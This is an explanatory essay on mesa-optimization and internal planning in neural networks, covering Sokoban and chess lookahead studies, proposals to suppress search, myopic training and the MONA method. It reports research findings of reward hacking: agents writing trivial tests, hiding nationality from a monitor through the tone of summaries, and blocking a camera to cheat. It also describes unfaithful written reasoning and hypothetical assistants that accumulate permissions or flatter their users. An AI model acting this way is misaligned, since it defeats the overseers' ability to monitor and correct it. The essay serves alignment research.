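Networks trained on games have learned to plan further ahead. One of the clearest demonstrations is *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung et al., 2025), co-authored by David Krueger, who in 2020 had doubted that anyone could stop mesa-optimization completely. The paper studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. A careless push can make the puzzle impossible to finish, so planning ahead helps.

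Nobody had built a planner into this agent. It was *model-free*, meaning its designers gave it no explicit model of how its actions change the world. It learned from 250 million moves and ran three rounds of internal computation before each one.

Bush and colleagues counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on the result. They looked for plans by training probes to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. The probes were too small to compute these directions on their own, and similar probes given only the board did far worse. When drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

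The researchers could then watch a plan develop. In one level, the agent began with an obvious route for a box, found it blocked, and replaced it with a longer one. In others, it extended a path forward from a box or backward from a target, often working on several paths at once. Bush and colleagues compare this to *bidirectional search*, a standard method that works from both ends of a problem until the paths meet. By altering the plan inside the network, they could make the agent form and carry out a plan they had chosen. The plans also appeared at the same stage of training as the agent's ability to play better with extra time to compute.

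This agent does much of what the 2019 definition requires. It forms possible plans, which can extend to the end of a level, and discards the ones that fail. However, the experiment does not identify an explicitly represented objective that the agent uses to rank its plans.

The planning is also confined to one game. Each location in the agent's memory corresponds to a square of the Sokoban board, so it is hard to see how the agent could plan anything else. Its plans put boxes on targets, which training rewarded, but that doesn't prove that it has the intended goal. The test levels were like the training levels, and a different goal that coincides with the intended one on such levels would lead to the same plans, just as the maze agent's preference for red leads it to red doors.

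A year earlier, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues had found lookahead in the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program (*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, 2024). The network can propose a move on its own, without the tree search that the full program runs. They chose puzzles with a single best line of play that is hard to find without considering later moves, then interfered with the network's activity at individual squares. Interference had unusually large effects at the squares where later moves in the correct line would land, which means that the network was using those moves to choose its first one.

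Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they could not tell whether Leela compares alternatives. They also warned that chess may favor lookahead more than most tasks do, and that their results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found evidence that the network considers several sequences of moves. It could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, using similar mechanisms for nearer and more distant moves. How it looked ahead varied greatly with the position.

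A network that looks ahead doesn't always act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines whether lookahead breaks down on puzzles that Leela "forgets", or works normally but is overridden. The paper concludes that learned priors, the network's general expectations about which moves are good, can override the lookahead. Someone who judged Leela by its moves alone could therefore underestimate its ability to plan. A developer trying to confirm that training had weakened a model's lookahead would face the same difficulty.

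Leela's lookahead and the Sokoban agent's planning are each specific to the game the network was trained on, and these studies report no goal apart from playing good moves.

### Regression inside a network

Some research uses the word "mesa-optimization" in a different sense. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to continue sequences in which a simple linear rule produces each item from the one before. The rule differs from sequence to sequence, so a network has to estimate it from earlier items to predict the next one. The researchers found evidence that their networks did this with something close to gradient descent, improving the estimate from layer to layer.

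Take the sequence 1, 2, 4, where each number is w times the previous one. The network has to find w, and it can measure how badly a guess fits by adding up the squared errors:

L(w) = ½[(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)²]

The slope of this function is 5w − 10. Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly moves it against the slope. If the first guess is 0 and each step is a tenth of the slope, the guesses run 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, approaching 2. The prediction for the next number, 4w, rises from 0 to 4, 6 and 7, approaching the correct answer of 8. If each layer of a network performs one of these steps, the network runs a small optimization every time it makes a prediction.

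This fits the 2019 definition well, since the network searches for the value that does best on an internal objective. But that objective is only to fit the numbers in the current sequence, which helps with the task the network was trained on. The network doesn't choose between courses of action, and it looks no further ahead than the next item. A rule against all internal optimization would forbid the Sokoban agent's planning and also this fitting, which has little to do with the dangers that Hubinger and colleagues described. The result is therefore a reason to ask what an internal optimizer is for and how far ahead it looks, as well as whether one exists.

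### Planning in writing

Language models now do much of their planning in words. Developers use reinforcement learning to train them to write out their reasoning before they answer. In that reasoning, a model can list options, try one, notice a mistake and go back. Bush and colleagues compare their agent's revised routes to the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1, a language model from 2025 that learned to correct itself. Maar and colleagues call planning *explicit* when the plan is part of the model's output and *implicit* when it exists only in the network's activations.

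Written planning avoids the cap that Maxwell expected on internal lookahead. A transformer has a fixed number of layers to work with before each word, but it can read what it has already written, so a longer text allows more steps of reasoning. A model can also use written planning on any problem it can describe, not only those with a board or a verse form.

Training on written reasoning may also encourage planning inside the network. Hanna and Ameisen point out that when a model learns by predicting existing text, its mistakes don't carry forward. If it predicts "a" where the text has "an", its next prediction still follows "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict. A model trained by reinforcement on text it wrote itself has to continue from the wrong article. They suggest that such a model faces more pressure to plan, though they did not test this.

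A written plan is easier to supervise than activity inside a network because people can read it, but it may not describe what the network did. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, then asked how it had found the answer. It described the school method of carrying the one. Inside the network, one pathway had computed an approximate sum of around 92 while another had computed the last digit, 5. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers nudged models toward a wrong answer and the models then wrote reasoning to justify it. Maar and colleagues argue that the model must already have had the answer in those cases when it began to write the reasoning.

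The tasks that agents complete show how capable both kinds of planning have become. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction that March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, to its chart *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

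METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the latest figure is a lower bound. The 16 hours are also the time a person would need, and the agent may take much more or less. A long time horizon doesn't mean the agent planned the whole task at the start, since it can work in short steps and respond to what it finds. The measure depends only on whether the agent succeeds, so it can't distinguish between written planning, planning inside the network, and well-practiced routines.

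## Can internal optimization be prevented completely, and at what cost?

The Sokoban agent learned to plan because planning solved more levels. To prevent mesa-optimization completely, developers would have to remove whatever makes search worth learning and give up the abilities that search provides.

### How training divides its effort

Hubinger and colleagues proposed a simple model of when training produces a mesa-optimizer. Suppose an agent faces N kinds of situation, and each needs a completely different policy. Training applies P bits of optimization, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. These bits can go toward heuristics, each of which helps in only one kind of situation, or toward a general search procedure, which helps in all of them.

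Let x be the bits of optimization that the search supplies in each situation, and let f(x) be the training bits needed to produce a search that strong. The remaining bits go to heuristics and have to cover all N situations, so the total for each situation is

(P − f(x))/N + x

The model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this total largest.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose training has 100 bits to use on a maze agent, and x bits of search take f(x) = x² of them, so each extra bit of search takes more than the one before. With ten kinds of maze, the best choice is x = 5. The search takes 25 bits of training, and the other 75 give each kind of maze 7.5 bits of heuristics. Together with the 5 bits of search, each kind gets 12.5 bits. If the agent learned only heuristics, each kind would get 10.

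| Kinds of maze | Bits of search | Training bits spent on search | Total bits per maze | Total with heuristics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 5 |

The difference between the last two columns is what the agent loses when internal optimization is prevented completely. It is 1% of the total with two kinds of maze and half the total with twenty. Developers could make up the loss by training for longer, but a diverse environment would require far more training. With 1,000 kinds of maze, the agent would still get 10 bits from search, and matching that with heuristics alone would take 10,000 bits of training, a hundred times the original budget.

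Suppose developers impose a penalty of 0.1 for every training bit used for search. With ten kinds of maze, the training bits used for search fall from 25 to 6.25, and the search shrinks from 5 bits to 2.5. A larger penalty would weaken the search further but not remove it, because under this f the first small amount of search takes almost no training bits. A finite penalty on training bits can eliminate search only if the first bits used for it produce a limited amount of search per bit. If f(x) were 2x + x², for example, a penalty of 0.4 would be enough. A penalty on x itself also works with the original f. It halves the search at 0.5 per bit and eliminates it at 1 per bit, where it cancels everything the search contributes.

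In practice, developers can't penalize either quantity, because nobody can measure how many bits of search a network contains. They can penalize computation, but this also penalizes heuristics, which use computation too.

A real search procedure probably also needs some extra bits before it can search at all. Gradient descent improves a network in small steps, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it helps. If the search in the example needs an extra 30 bits to start, the best choice is no search for ten kinds of maze and a search of 5.5 bits for eleven. If gradient descent can find that search, a slightly more varied training set could take the agent from no search to fairly strong search, and its developers would not see a weak stage in between that could warn them.

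Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions. Real situations overlap, and a heuristic learned in one maze often helps in another, so heuristics take less training to learn than the model suggests.

### What developers could change

The same paper lists features of training that should make mesa-optimizers more or less likely. A penalty on running time should make them less likely, because it favors heuristics worked out in advance, during training. A penalty on program length should make them more likely. A list of every turn in a large maze is long, while a procedure for solving any maze is short, so a length penalty might produce a general maze-solver even if the training data contained only one maze. Many ordinary techniques favor short programs to some degree, including penalties on large parameters and designs that reuse the same parameters in several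 places.

Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer. According to a summary in the discussion of *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, Hubinger later argued that if search is the most efficient way to do some task, one can construct a task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. In that case, even an extreme penalty on computation would not be guaranteed to prevent mesa-optimization.

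Limiting memory should also help, because a network that can store intermediate results has more time to search. But language models can store these results in the text they write, so a strict limit would prevent the long written reasoning that current models use on hard problems. Another option is to avoid tasks that require a model to predict people, which would rule out training on human writing. People often plan, and a system that can reason about their plans may be able to use the same ability to make its own.

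A table that stores a separate output for every input is the only design on the list that rules out mesa-optimization with certainty, because it can't search. But it also can't respond sensibly to an input it has never stored. The other measures only change how likely mesa-optimization is.

### Does gradient descent favor search at all?

Prevention would be much easier if training rarely favored search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that it is mainly human programmers who prefer short programs, because their time is expensive. Gradient descent instead favors the best approximate solution within a fixed budget, such as 50 sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of memory. A search can be shorter than the policy it replaces, but gradient descent hardly selects for shortness. The essay makes an exception for domains with few shortcuts, such as randomly generated mazes.

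John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, disagreed about what search is. He uses the word for any general method that accepts a wide range of objectives and returns a plan for each. By his definition, people are searching when they solve hard problems, even though they mostly think about subproblems and analogies and compare few complete solutions. The essay's author called that kind of thinking "not very search-like", so the disagreement is partly about what the word means. Another commenter expected networks to learn many heuristics and use them to make a search more efficient.

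The planning in Leela and the Sokoban agent fits that expectation. Both networks have a fixed amount of computation per move, yet gradient descent still produced lookahead in them. Both also play games where a natural-looking move can lose, so they may fall under the essay's exception. Developers therefore can't rely on gradient descent to avoid search, but how strongly it favors search probably varies a lot between tasks.

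### Maxwell's fixes

In 2020, John Maxwell proposed ways to remove a language model's incentive to look ahead. The simplest was to train it to fill in words missing from the middle of a text, as Google did with its 2018 model BERT. A model that can see the text after a gap has less need to predict it. Maxwell noted that some incentive would remain, for example when the missing words are a strong player's chess moves, and that it was unclear how well such a model could write. One commenter, who had worked on language models for about eight months, pointed out that filling gaps and continuing a text differ only in which words training hides. The commenter's intuition was that the more often training hides everything after a given point, the better the model will write. If so, the training that improves a model's writing also rewards looking ahead.

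Maxwell's other idea keeps next-word prediction but blocks any progress that lookahead could explain. It uses the amplified model described earlier, which runs a beam search before every word. In the poem about cheeses, the plain model gave "marigold" a probability of 30%, and the amplified model gave it about 56%. Maxwell went through five versions of this idea.

The first version skips any training update that would move the plain model toward the amplified model's forecast. Training skips the update if the next word is "marigold", because the amplified model did better, but makes the update if the word is "orange". Skipping updates biases what the model learns, in addition to slowing training, which was the drawback Maxwell expected. Suppose that of 100 similar poems, 60 continue with "marigold" and 40 with "orange". The model learns only from the 40, so it will drift toward predicting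 "orange" every time.

The second version penalizes the model for agreeing with the amplified forecast. Maxwell himself recognized that this penalty might teach the model the beam search it was meant to prevent, because a model has to work out what the forecast is to avoid it reliably. The commenter had also found that objectives of this kind tend to make all of a model's predictions vaguer or shift probability onto bad answers.

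In the third version, updates can go in either direction, but training rescales them so that on average the model moves neither toward the amplified forecast nor away from it. This prevents the drift toward "orange", and training runs faster because it skips less. However, the model stays at 30% for "marigold" when the right figure is 60%. It could have corrected this by learning a harmless heuristic, that "marigold" is easier to rhyme, but the method only compares forecasts, so it blocks the heuristic too. Maxwell also pointed out that beam search keeps only a few continuations, so it provides no information about first words outside that set, and a model could still benefit from looking ahead for those.

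To close the gap, the fourth version would sample from all possible continuations instead of keeping the best few. Maxwell wasn't sure how to do this in practice.

The fifth version trains a second system, a "lookahead amplifier", to improve the language model's forecasts using any kind of lookahead it can find. Training then blocks average movement toward the amplifier's forecasts. Developers would retrain the amplifier as the model changed and run it alongside the finished model, so that users still benefited from lookahead. They would also test the model against a form of lookahead never used in training. Maxwell described this version as even less fully specified than the sampling one. It also depends on a learned system that searches in ways nobody designed, though that system would at least be separate from the language model.

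In all five versions, a model can still optimize in ways the chosen method doesn't cover. For example, Maxwell suggested that a model given a text about a newly discovered animal might work out what the animal is like by generating and refining candidates, which doesn't much resemble looking ahead at words. Any objective that rewards better predictions also gives a model a reason to think ahead, so the commenter expected that if training blocks what beam search would find, the model will learn a kind of lookahead that beam search doesn't detect. Maxwell thought this problem was manageable, because blocking beam search also removes the incentive for other kinds of lookahead where they help in the same cases.

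He and the commenter agreed that someone should build a test, and Maxwell suggested the travelling-salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Suppose a driver has to visit towns 1 km east, 5 km east and 2 km west of home. Always going to the nearest unvisited town means driving 16 km, but visiting both eastern towns before going west takes only 14 km. Maxwell proposed training a transformer on many problems where the nearest-town rule fails, starting with easy ones, to see whether it learned to search. Researchers could then apply the fixes and see whether they stopped it from searching. Nobody appears to have published such a test, so there is no experimental evidence that any of the fixes would work.

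### What programs lose without search

Nobody has measured how much worse a network performs without its internal search, because nobody knows how to remove that search reliably. Researchers have measured how much weaker board-game programs play without *external* search, in which ordinary code calls the network on many possible positions before choosing a move. This gives some idea of how much search helps, but it doesn't measure the effect of removing internal search.

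Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to train a network to approximate the results of a search. They took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained transformers to predict those estimates. Their program compares options only one move ahead, by getting the network's estimate for each legal move and playing the move with the highest one.

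The largest network had 270 million parameters and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It did worse against other programs, rating 2299 in a tournament where the version of Stockfish that had labeled its training data rated 2711. These are Elo ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means scoring about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

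The cleanest comparison is between the same network with and without search. Leela's value network, which estimates who is winning, rated 2418 when it chose the move with the best estimate. The full Leela program, with 400 simulations per move, rated 2858. With a lead of 440 rating points, the version with search should score about 93% against the version without it. AlphaZero, an earlier program from DeepMind, gained 478 rating points from search in the same kind of comparison.

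Playing without search also caused a failure that doesn't show up in the ratings. In a position with several ways to force a win, the 270-million-parameter network might begin one and then switch to another, because it has no record of what it was doing. To address this, the researchers let Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all looked winning, which brought back a little search.

Complete prevention would probably lower a program's rating by more than 440 points. Labeling the training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days of Stockfish's time, about 24 years, so the network depended on earlier search. A network without external search may also look ahead internally, as Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) reports that another Leela network, which plays without search, can find a famous king march by the grandmaster Nigel Short.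 The 440 points are therefore the loss from giving up external search while keeping whatever lookahead the network has learned.

Newer results still show a large gap between playing with and without search. The program in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) was rated 1,658 when its network played without search and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. A much smaller network trained to copy the main one reached 2,873 with the same amount of search, over 1,200 points higher than the main network without search.

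Most of the gain came from the early searches. Going from 10,000 searches to 100,000 added only 137 of the 1,593 points. Cutting the search by 90% therefore loses 137 points, and removing the rest loses another 1,456. Partial suppression can thus sacrifice far less performance than complete prevention, at least for external search in chess. But the loss is small because the reduced search is still nearly as strong, which offers little reassurance about safety.

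Networks that play without search have improved too. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that some play at up to human master strength with almost no search, though their ratings depend on whom they play. The competitive problem remains, because a better network also improves programs that search. *Chessformer* (2026) introduced a 191-million-parameter network that plays without search. When its developers put it into the full Leela program, versions of the program won tournaments that included Stockfish.

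*Beyond Search-Imitation* also proposes training these networks on the results of games they play without search, whereas earlier networks learned to imitate a program that searches. Such training rewards anything inside the network that helps it win, including lookahead. Banning external search could therefore increase the pressure for internal search, which is harder to see.

Extra training can replace some search. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 AlphaZero-style models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training computation reduced the computation needed during play about fifteenfold at the same playing strength. At that rate, a program that examines 64 positions per move would need roughly 34 times as much training to play as well without search.

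Jones suggests that the exchange works this way because a search during play has to handle only the current position, while training has to prepare for all of them. Hubinger and colleagues divided by N for the same reason. Small-board Hex is a favorable case because its rules are simple and a program can generate as many practice games as it needs. An assistant that deals with unfamiliar problems every day would presumably need much more extra training to replace its search.

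Some people think this whole approach would sacrifice too much ability. The forum post *Do mesa-optimization problems correlate with low-slack?* (sudo, 2022) described a common view that models are safer when training leaves them some slack, meaning less pressure to optimize, and asked whether reducing that slack might balance inner and outer alignment risks. A user named aog replied that more optimization could well make misaligned goals more coherent, but rejected slack as a solution because hard optimization is what makes AI capable of interesting things. aog thought the "alignment tax", meaning the ability lost for the sake of safety, would be too high. The chess results support this objection to complete prevention, but they also show that partial reduction can sacrifice little ability.

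### Moving the search outside the network

Developers might avoid most of this downside by running the search in ordinary code, where they can see it. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that learning its own search would help a network less if it already had one built in. Maxwell proposed running a lookahead amplifier alongside the finished model for the same purpose. He also imagined a program that would keep a population of texts, use a BERT-style model to alter and combine them, and select the most plausible.

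He argued that a search for plausible text is easier to reason about than one with an unknown mesa-objective. An agent that arose inside the network might look for ways to attack the computer it runs on, whereas a search for plausible text probably would not. Developers also understand external search better and can change its strength without retraining the model, as they already do in chess by setting the number of searches per move.

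Providing an external search doesn't always prevent a network from learning to search internally. Leela's developers built its network for use with a tree search, but the network still learned to look ahead. Some internal lookahead presumably makes the network's output more useful to the tree search.

Maxwell also acknowledged that moving the search leaves the system as a whole able to make devious plans or look for harmful ideas. *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* judges a system by its consequences, and by that standard external search is just as concerning if it makes the system just as effective. External search may even be worse. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* suggests that explicit search for a simple objective is brittle, and that programmers are drawn to it because it's easy to write and understand. A network trained end to end might then be safer than a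 transparent program that thoroughly pursues a slightly wrong objective.

Today's language-model agents only partly match what Maxwell had in mind. The code around the model is often a simple loop that feeds text and the results of the model's actions back into it, while the model proposes the next step, evaluates progress and determines when to stop. People can read the text, and developers can limit the number of steps. But the model learned its search procedure during training, so developers don't understand it as well as they understand beam search.

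Even when people write the entire search procedure, the standard it uses to judge options may come from training. Suppose the developers of the maze agent replace its internal search with an ordinary route planner and use the network only to score how desirable each destination is. If every door in training was red, the network may have learned to give high scores to red things. The planner will then find an efficient route to the nearest red object, and inspecting the planner's code will not reveal any mistake.

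## What does limiting lookahead achieve?

Programmers who write a search can set its depth in the code. A network that has learned to look ahead has no such setting, so its developers have to limit something else and see whether the lookahead shrinks too. They can restrict the computation the model has for planning, for example by giving it fewer layers, or restrict how far ahead training counts reward, but neither determines how far ahead the model plans.

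Limiting an agent's computation only loosely limits how far ahead it can look. Suppose the maze agent finds three turnings at every junction. To compare every route ten junctions deep, it must examine 3¹⁰ = 59,049 routes. If its developers cut its computation by 90%, it can still examine about 5,900, enough to compare every route seven junctions deep. If it then learns to ignore one of the three turnings at each junction, it can use the same computation to search twelve junctions deep, which is further than before the cut.

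A system may also need to look ahead even when it is rewarded immediately for each action. For example, a chess teacher might mark each of a pupil's moves as soon as it is played and give no credit for winning. The pupil would still have to look ahead to find moves the teacher will mark highly.

### How a short horizon blocks a long scheme

Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less: a reward k steps away counts for γᵏ of its value. Suppose an act costs 1 now and gains 10 five steps later. The gain is worth

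γ = 0.9: 10 × 0.9⁵ = 5.9

γ = 0.5: 10 × 0.5⁵ = 0.31

At 0.9 the agent gains more from the act than it gives up, but at 0.5 it doesn't, and the break-even point is about 0.63. Many dangerous schemes have this structure, because an agent must first give something up, such as the time it takes to disable a sensor, to gain later.

Discounting doesn't block such a scheme if the gain is large enough. At γ = 0.5, any gain above 32 would make up for the same loss. *Myopic training* sets γ to 0, so each action earns reward only for its immediate result, and no later gain can make up for a loss now. As a compromise, training might use a fixed cutoff, counting the next three steps in full and ignoring everything after them. This removes the direct reward for a gain five steps away, whatever its size.

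Limiting lookahead doesn't stop a scheme in which every step is rewarded immediately. Suppose an office assistant is rewarded for finishing each day's work quickly, and each new access permission speeds up that day's work. An assistant trained with γ = 0 will request a permission every day. After fifty days it will have fifty permissions, just as if it had planned to accumulate them. A chatbot that earns approval for each flattering answer also doesn't need to look ahead to make its users dependent on flattery. A shorter horizon won't help there, but removing the model's influence on people from its objective might.

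### MONA

The drawback of fully short-sighted training is that many useful actions only bring benefits later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed a way around this called *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval). It targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps, none of which is sufficient alone.

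Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action a that maximizes the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

r(s, a) + E[ γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + … ]

Here s is the current situation, and r₁ and r₂ are the rewards one and two steps later. MONA replaces the second part with an overseer's judgment:

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A person, a hand-written rule or another model can provide the approval, but it must not depend on what happens after the action. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, as long as the overseer can see why they are useful.

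Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. In the two with language models, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether reward for the second step also reinforced the first.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write a program to pass them. Another copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were correct, but not whether they were thorough. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write trivial tests. For a problem about sorting a list, it wrote the same test ten times using the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Weak tests increase the agent's reward only in the next step, when it writes the program, so MONA gave it no incentive to write them. The MONA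 agent wrote a program that sorts. It received less measured reward than the other agent but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back.

In the second environment, a loan office, the agent summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalized any reference to nationality. The researchers set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

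The MONA agent reached roughly that level. The ordinary agent exceeded it, although the monitor almost never caught it mentioning nationality. It had learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and raising doubts about an English applicant with identical finances. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

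In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training began. A monitor may therefore miss hidden reasoning even if developers never trained the model to evade monitoring.

The third environment was a game on a small grid. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the designers expect one box per game. The agent can earn more by first blocking the camera with another box. For example, pushing in one box in 6 steps without blocking the camera would earn 0.94, while blocking it and pushing in two boxes in 15 steps would earn 1.85. The agent learned to leave the camera unblocked when its horizon was one step, and to block it when the horizon was longer.

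In other runs of this game, Farquhar and colleagues started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. MONA therefore changes what training reinforces, and doesn't just keep the agent from discovering the trick. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more steps, the agent cheated only at longer horizons. To choose a safe horizon from this, a developer would need to know how many steps the shortest harmful scheme takes, and nobody knows that in advance.

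This is good evidence that the method works on a small scale, but each language-model task lasted only two steps, and the longer game was a toy problem. In the programming task, the researchers also had to tell Gemini that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise it had little left to learn. They tried a fourth environment, an auction where two agents might collude, but even ordinary reinforcement learning didn't produce lasting collusion, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent.

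### The cost, and the overseer's foresight

MONA agents earn less reward than ordinary agents almost by definition. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and only later recognized it as brilliant. An overseer who approved moves in advance would probably have rejected it. MONA rules out strategies that people can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. In 2025 its developers judged that this tradeoff was not yet worthwhile, since people could still detect and correct most reward hacking.

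The loss depends on how good the overseer is. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent behaves optimally if approval equals the true long-term value of each action under the best possible policy, but an overseer who knew those values would hardly need the agent. A more useful theorem shows that if approval reflects how well an imperfect expert would do after each action, the agent does at least as well as that expert, because it can pick the best first step from every position.

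In the camera game, the researchers added random errors to the approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to perform well, though at some horizons it still performed well without cheating. It also needed a longer horizon to solve the task when it received no approval, but it cheated less than it did with very inaccurate approval.

The approval must also be a forecast. In one version of the loan task, the researchers gave the agent's summary to a separate, unchanging model and used the reward for that model's decision as approval. Hidden nationality returned because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the other model, even though this kind of approval looks like a more accurate forecast. A prediction market could fail in the same way. Traders might notice the hidden clue and correctly predict a high reward, and an overseer who relied on their forecast would approve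 the trick without knowing about it. In the extreme case, the overseer lets the agent finish, observes the result and rewards each step accordingly, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the camera game's perfect overseer with a trained one. For comparison, he used data released by the original team. In those data, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%. His analysis confirms what the original data show, but he didn't independently repeat the training. In Heath's own runs, the best agent with a trained overseer never cheated, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9% of games. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely push a box into a hole can't be expected to cheat, so its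 lack of cheating is little evidence about whether trained overseers are safe.

MONA also doesn't prevent harm that an agent can do in one step. In the programming task, an agent could write a program that recognizes each test and prints the expected answer. Developers are supposed to choose steps small enough that no single one can do unacceptable damage, which may be hard when the agent is very capable. A longer horizon also doesn't always bring more reward. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, then −10, then 100, and another gives −1, then 10, then −100. An agent that counts one step takes the first path and ends with 91, while one that counts two steps takes the second and ends with −91. Farquhar and colleagues use an example with these totals to explain why they can't offer a general guarantee. A short-sighted agent may stumble into a long scheme because the first step happens to be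 rewarded, though they consider this much less dangerous than an agent that looks for such schemes.

### Short-sighted training, far-sighted models

A model can look ahead in order to predict something or in order to bring it about. Language models that learn from existing text have a reason to do only the first. In John Maxwell's poem about cheeses, "orange" had a probability of 70% and "marigold" 30%. Training penalizes a forecast by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual word, so an honest forecast has an average penalty of

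−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 = 0.61

Suppose the rest of the poem would be much easier to predict after "marigold". A model that optimized for an easy poem might raise the probability of "marigold" to 90%. Its average penalty would rise to 1.64, and it would gain nothing later, because the poet has already written the poem. Predicting later lines benefits the model only if it helps the model guess the current word. If developers instead train the model on text it writes itself and reward the whole passage, the model can increase its reward by steering toward an easy ending.

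Even next-word training doesn't completely prevent lookahead in the model's internal computation. In a transformer, the computation at later positions uses the internal activity at earlier ones. Training on an error at the tenth word can therefore change the computation at the third, and the model may learn to prepare information there that is useless for the fourth word but helps with the tenth.

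Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, tested two explanations for why a model's computation at one position can help it predict later words. One is *pre-caching*, where the model computes something that doesn't help with the next word because it will help later. The other is *breadcrumbs*, where the model computes whatever helps with the next word, and some of that happens to help later too. To separate the two, they used a form of myopic training that adjusts the computation at each position only for that position's own prediction. They found little pre-caching in ordinary text with models the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but it mattered more in larger models.

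Later work supports both explanations, depending on the task. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Gemma 2, an open model from Google. The researchers trained simple predictors to guess words up to five tokens ahead from the model's internal activity. If pre-caching explained the model's lookahead, these predictors should have relied most on the pre-cached features. Instead, they relied more on features that served the next word directly. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

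*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that how far ahead a model plans depends on what it has to learn. The researchers trained models on strings from an artificial grammar and on finding paths, then measured how much information a model's internal activity carried about its later output. In the grammar task, the information was mostly about the next few tokens. In the longer path-finding task, the activity also carried a good deal of information about tokens further ahead, even in models trained only to predict the next token. Training that scores one token at a time can therefore produce planning over many tokens when the next one depends on the whole path. This is consistent with the way some models choose a rhyme before they begin a line.

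Myopic training removes one reason for a model to acquire a long-term goal, but it can't rule out that the model cares about later results, because it selects behavior and not objectives. A deceptively aligned model that acquired a long-term objective earlier in training would give the highest-scoring answer at every step, so myopic training would leave that objective in place. Farquhar and colleagues similarly acknowledge that if developers have given a model a "character", it may pursue reward hacks that this training never encouraged.

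### How much can a model think without writing?

Developers can limit how many steps of computation a model performs in a row, instead of changing the reward. Each layer of a transformer can do many computations in parallel, but a step that depends on the previous step's result has to come after it. The model therefore can't do a calculation with more dependent steps than its layers allow, unless it writes down intermediate results and reads them back.

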